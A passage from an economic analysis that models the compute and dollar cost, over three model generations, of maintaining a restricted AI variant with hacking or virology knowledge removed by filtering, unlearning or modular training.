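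The circuits moved even for tasks the models already did well. The parts in the attention layers shifted more than those in the MLP layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. For arithmetic, training only the 800 parts the researchers had located beforehand worked no better than training 800 random ones.

The old map worked better for unlearning biology. The model got 73.6% of the WMDP biology questions wrong when the researchers changed only the mapped parts, compared with 71.6% when they changed random parts and 68.5% when they changed everything. For a pattern-copying skill that relies on attention, changing the mapped parts and changing random parts gave almost the same results, 95.5% and 95.2%. An old map may therefore have some value for removing facts about viruses. Hacking also involves practical skill, and if the location of that skill in the model shifts as much as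 the locations of the skills in this test, the lab would have to find it again after each update.

Using a map made after fine-tuning improved the results on arithmetic, but a lab has to fine-tune the model before it can make one. GRAM's modules would remove the need to search for the skill, provided post-training doesn't move it.

### The share of time a variant is current

Let T be the interval between flagship releases and L the delay before the matching restricted variant is ready. The variant is current for this share of the time:

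(T − L) ÷ T

An interval of 10 weeks is close to the recent pace of releases, and 20 weeks is close to how often Anthropic's data cutoffs have moved. A delay of one week is reasonable for unlearning and its tests. A delay of eight weeks allows six weeks for a filtered pretraining run that starts after the flagship is finished, and two weeks for post-training and tests.

| | Delay of 1 week | Delay of 8 weeks |
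|---|---|---|
| New flagship every 10 weeks | 90% | 20% |
| New flagship every 20 weeks | 95% | 60% |

The 20% figure assumes that every release has a new base. If only every second release does, and renewing the variant on an existing base takes three weeks, the variant is current for two weeks after one release and seven after the next. That is nine of every 20 weeks, or 45% of the time. Running the filtered pretraining at the same time as the flagship's would raise the share further, but the lab would need twice as many chips at once. If L is as long as T, the variant is never current.

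An outdated variant can still be useful. Anthropic already lists Fable 5 as a legacy model but has committed to keep it available until at least June 9, 2027. The disadvantage of updating a variant late depends on how much better the new flagship is at research and whether the lab lets its researchers use the flagship in the meantime. If they can use it, a long delay removes much of the reason for having a restricted assistant.

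### Changing the list of restrictions

A lab may also discover a danger that it had not thought to restrict. It can respond within days by using unlearning, which needs only a finished model and a new forget set. Filtering can't remove what the model has already learned. GRAM can't either, because the new subject has no module and knowledge of it is spread through the rest of the model.

If filtered runs start every 20 weeks and take eight weeks to produce a usable model, the lab waits between eight and 28 weeks for a base without the new capability, or 18 on average. It could start an extra run immediately for $20 million. A cheaper plan is to use unlearning to remove the new subject from the existing variant as a stopgap, then add that subject to the filter for the next scheduled run.

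Later removals can weaken earlier ones. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) measured this in image-generating models. After the first deletion, the model's output resembled the deleted image less, but some of the resemblance returned with further deletions. The proposed remedy records how each deletion changed the model's responses to fixed inputs and makes later updates less likely to reverse those changes.

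*Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes the same problem for image classifiers and assumes that the developer no longer has the data it deleted earlier. That assumption is realistic when people ask a company to erase their personal information. A lab that restricts hacking has an easier task because it can keep its forget sets, take a fresh copy of the flagship, and unlearn the whole extended list at once. This costs little more than unlearning the new item alone. But if the lab has post-trained the variant separately, it would have to repeat that work on the fresh copy.

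Filters need changes even when the list of restricted topics stays the same. A keyword list will miss the name of an attack technique first described after the lab wrote the list. A classifier trained on human-written papers may not recognise the same material when a model has rephrased it as a tutorial or a worked solution, and Anthropic says that the training data for Sonnet 5.5 included synthetic data from other models.

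Retraining the classifier costs much less than applying and testing it. Repeating the steps that produced the *Deep Ignorance* classifier would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $400 at the example model's price per FLOP. If the lab wants the new classifier to check old documents too, reprocessing the whole corpus would cost about $160,000. Testing the new filter with a pair of pretraining runs at the size used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost another $62,000.

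The list of restricted subjects can also get shorter, for instance if the assistant is needed for a biosecurity project that involves virology. With GRAM, the lab switches the virology module back on. With unlearning, it starts again from the flagship and leaves virology off the list. A filtered model has to be trained on the virology documents that were removed, so a lab that filters should keep removed documents, sorted by subject.

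## A worked budget over three model generations

This budget compares all these methods for a hypothetical developer that maintains a flagship and one restricted variant for three generations. The first flagship's final training run costs 100 units. The developer's compute for research and development (R&D) that year, including the run, costs 1,000 units. This ratio is close to OpenAI's in 2024.

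### Frontier costs in 2026

Converting the budget from units to dollars requires the price of a frontier run, which companies rarely publish. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive run to date. By July 2026 the cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is a doubling each year. The estimates cover energy and a share of the hardware's price, so renting the same chips would probably cost more.

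Another calculation gives faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the compute in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, while AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective. Dividing 4.5 by 1.3 shows costs growing about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the budget is based on costs doubling instead.

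Company accounts offer a rough check on the size of a run. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing put compute and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research firm Sacra gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

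These totals include the cost of serving customers. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to R&D, and a tenth of that half to final runs, the company was spending about $2 billion a year on those runs. With a new base model every 20 weeks, each run would cost about $760 million. Both fractions are guesses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a reporting scheme with an example disclosure in which 66% of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research. The budget uses $500 million for the first run, so a unit is worth $5 million and R&D compute is worth $5 billion.

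### The assumptions

| Item | Value in the first generation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship's final run | 80 units for pretraining, 20 for post-training | Between DeepSeek's and xAI's proportions |
| Growth | One generation a year, each costing twice the last | Record training costs since 2023 |
| Filtering or labelling | 1 unit | Under 1% of pretraining |
| Trial runs | A tenth of the training that the method changes, then a fortieth in later generations | Assumed |
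| Post-training a separate variant | 20 units, or 10 at half the flagship's size | Assumed to scale with model size |
| Testing | 1 unit | Assumed |
| Separate servers | 1 unit | Assumed |

R&D compute, testing and serving also double each year. Filtering stays at 1 unit because most of the labels carry over. The budget includes $5 million each for testing and serving, several times the earlier estimates for a smaller model, to allow for longer tests and more servers.

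The six methods enter the budget as follows:

- **Full filtered run:** The developer repeats pretraining and post-training in full.
- **UNDO at its strongest setting:** With the teacher included, distillation costs 80% to 107% as much as pretraining. The middle of that range is 75 units.
- **Unlearning:** The training costs less than a hundredth of a unit, and the variant needs no new post-training.
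- **Smaller student:** A model half the flagship's size learns from an unlearned teacher on a tenth of the pretraining text, for 7 units.
- **Branching:** Turning a copy of the restricted base into the flagship takes an assumed tenth of the cost of pretraining, or 8 units.
- **Modular run:** GRAM adds no second pretraining run, but each version has its own post-training.

### The total for each method

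The figures below are the extra cost of the restricted variant over three years. In that time, the flagship's final runs cost 100, 200 and 400 units, or 700 in total, and all R&D compute costs 7,000 units.

| Cost in units | Filtered run | UNDO | Unlearning | Half-size student | Branching | Modular run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or distillation | 560 | 525 | 0 | 49 | 56 | 0 |
| Filtering or labelling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
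| Trial runs | 20 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Post-training | 140 | 140 | 0 | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Testing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Serving | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lost flagship capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 34 |
| **Total** | **737** | **698** | **14** | **135** | **261** | **211** |
| Share of final runs | 105% | 100% | 2% | 19% | 37% | 30% |
| Share of R&D compute | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
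| In dollars | $3.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $70 million | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

UNDO saves only about 5% compared with retraining, and it has never reached full robustness on a production model. Unlearning costs about a fiftieth as much as a filtered run, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights. Almost all of the spending on unlearning goes to tests and servers.

Two thirds of the modular run's cost is post-training. If the developer could post-train both versions together without spreading hacking skill into the core, the total would fall to 71 units, or 1% of R&D compute, but nobody has tested whether this is possible. The budget leaves out the staff time needed to adapt the training code. However, the modular run is more than $2.6 billion cheaper than separate filtered runs, so it would still be cheaper even with a very large engineering bill.

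The student's figure is the least certain. If the student needed the full pretraining text instead of a tenth of it, distillation would take 467 units and the total would rise to 568, nearly as high as UNDO's.

### Pricing a weaker flagship

Branching and modular training both affect the flagship. The budget uses a compute ratio of 0.94 on general text for the modular flagship, or 6% less effective compute, in line with GRAM's scores in small experiments. That loss is 4.8 of 80 units in the first generation and 34 units over all three. For branching, the budget uses LoRA's score of 0.95, since Roland and colleagues found that fully retrained copies performed similarly.

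If the compute in frontier runs grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, a flagship with 6% less effective compute is about 15 days behind the trend. A developer might accept that delay, but lost sales could cost far more than the 4.8 units. In the first generation, a modular run saves 80 units, or $400 million, compared with a separate filtered run, not counting losses from the weaker flagship.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, $400 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. If the weaker flagship lost more than that in profitable sales, the separate run would be cheaper. If final runs cost $2 billion a year, as in the rough estimate for Anthropic, the threshold would be about 2.4%. Nobody has measured how a small change in pretraining loss affects sales.

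### Is a second run "prohibitively expensive"?

Roland and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, call training and deploying multiple models "prohibitively expensive", citing a 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues on the rising cost of frontier training. Speaking more generally, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called training and serving "a really big upfront cost" in an interview that R&D World quotes. Neither statement compares the cost of a second training run with the rest of a developer's R&D budget.

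One restricted variant looks affordable compared with Anthropic's spending. The first filtered variant, including tests and servers, costs 111 of the year's 1,000 units, or $555 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

Large developers also do not seem short of money. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, the company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion in debt for the buildout. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

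Chips are harder to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. The price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% by May 2026. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute that, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. An unplanned second run would probably have to use short-term compute. If that compute cost 50% more, the first filtered variant would cost about $830 million instead of $555 million.

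The developer could instead divert chips it uses to serve customers. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. At that ratio, $555 million of compute corresponds to $955 million in sales. The lost sales would be higher than this, because the expense also includes research that brings in no immediate revenue.

Taking the chips from research would slow the next flagship. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

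labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Diverting 111 of 1,000 units leaves 88.9% of the compute. With the same labour, progress falls to 0.889^0.45, or 94.8% of its former rate, which sets the developer back about 19 days over a year. The modular run diverts 31 units, not counting the weaker flagship, and sets the developer back about five days. The exponents are assumptions, but they illustrate why progress need not fall in proportion to compute.

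Delaying the flagship could be much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 3% a week. If new models had driven all of that growth, releasing each one a week later would have lowered third-quarter revenue by about $500 million, as much as the final run costs in this budget. The real effect would be smaller, because existing products also gained customers. The developer can avoid this delay by training the restricted variant second, but then the variant is out of date for longer.

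Staff time is also expensive. Twenty engineers at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 4 units. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $14 million per employee. If the company lost that much revenue for each of the twenty engineers it reassigned, it would lose $280 million, more than half the cost of a final run. The average overstates the effect of moving a few people, but a developer short of experienced pretraining engineers could still find them harder to spare than the chips.

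The variant may also exceed the budget of the team that wants it, even if the company can afford it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The same share of this developer's first-year R&D compute is 60 units. A filtered research assistant, at 111 units, would need nearly twice that safety allocation, a modular run about half of it, and unlearning about a thirtieth.

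Calling a single restricted variant "prohibitively expensive" is too strong if the company treats it as part of its main model programme. The claim is much more plausible for the five profiles that Roland and colleagues study, because four restricted variants from separate filtered runs would take 2,879 units over the three generations, or 41% of R&D compute.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time. Percentages are shares of the developer's R&D compute.

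| Change | Filtered run | Share | Modular run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 737 units | 10.5% | 211 units | 3.0% |
| Four restricted variants | 2,879 | 41% | 695 | 9.9% |
| Restricted variant half the flagship's size | 377 | 5.4% | not applicable | |
| Restricted variant a tenth the flagship's size | 89 | 1.3% | not applicable | |
| Final runs take 22.6% of R&D compute, as at MiniMax | 737 | 24% | 211 | 6.8% |
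| R&D compute triples each year while run costs double | 737 | 5.7% | 211 | 1.6% |
| Post-training takes half of each final run | 730 | 10.4% | 401 | 5.7% |
| Variant needs a tenth as many experiments as the flagship | 1,347 | 19% | 821 | 12% |

The cost of filtering depends most on the size of the variant. Reducing the variant to a tenth of the flagship's size cuts the total by a factor of eight and makes a separately filtered model cheaper than a modular run. An alignment team should therefore find out how small its assistant can be before choosing an expensive method. A much smaller model may be too weak for the research, and the budget doesn't include that loss.

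A developer can also let the variant become smaller relative to the flagship over time. It could pay for one filtered run in the first generation, then update that base each year with a tenth as much text and repeat the post-training. If the variant stayed at its original size, the total would be about 181 units. But the flagship's final run costs four times as much in the third generation as in the first, so by then the variant would probably be much less capable than the flagship.

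The modular run is clearly cheaper when there are more profiles. Its four restricted variants cost 695 units, less than a single variant from filtered runs, even with the flagship's compute ratio lowered to 0.90. However, separate post-training reduces the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report. Including the flagship's own runs, five filtered models cost 3,579 units and five modular ones cost 1,395, a ratio of about 2.6.

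The share of R&D that goes to final runs affects only how large the bill looks, while the number of experiments also affects the bill itself. This developer spends 900 units on work other than the first final run, so repeating a tenth of that work costs 90 units, more than the second pretraining run. Developers haven't published how many experiments a restricted variant needs, and that number is the most important missing figure for a lab that already knows what size of model it wants.

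Faster growth in run costs mainly raises the dollar total. If run costs rose 3.5-fold a year instead of doubling, three generations of filtered variants would cost about $8.8 billion instead of $3.7 billion, but that would still be about 105% of the cost of the flagship's final runs.
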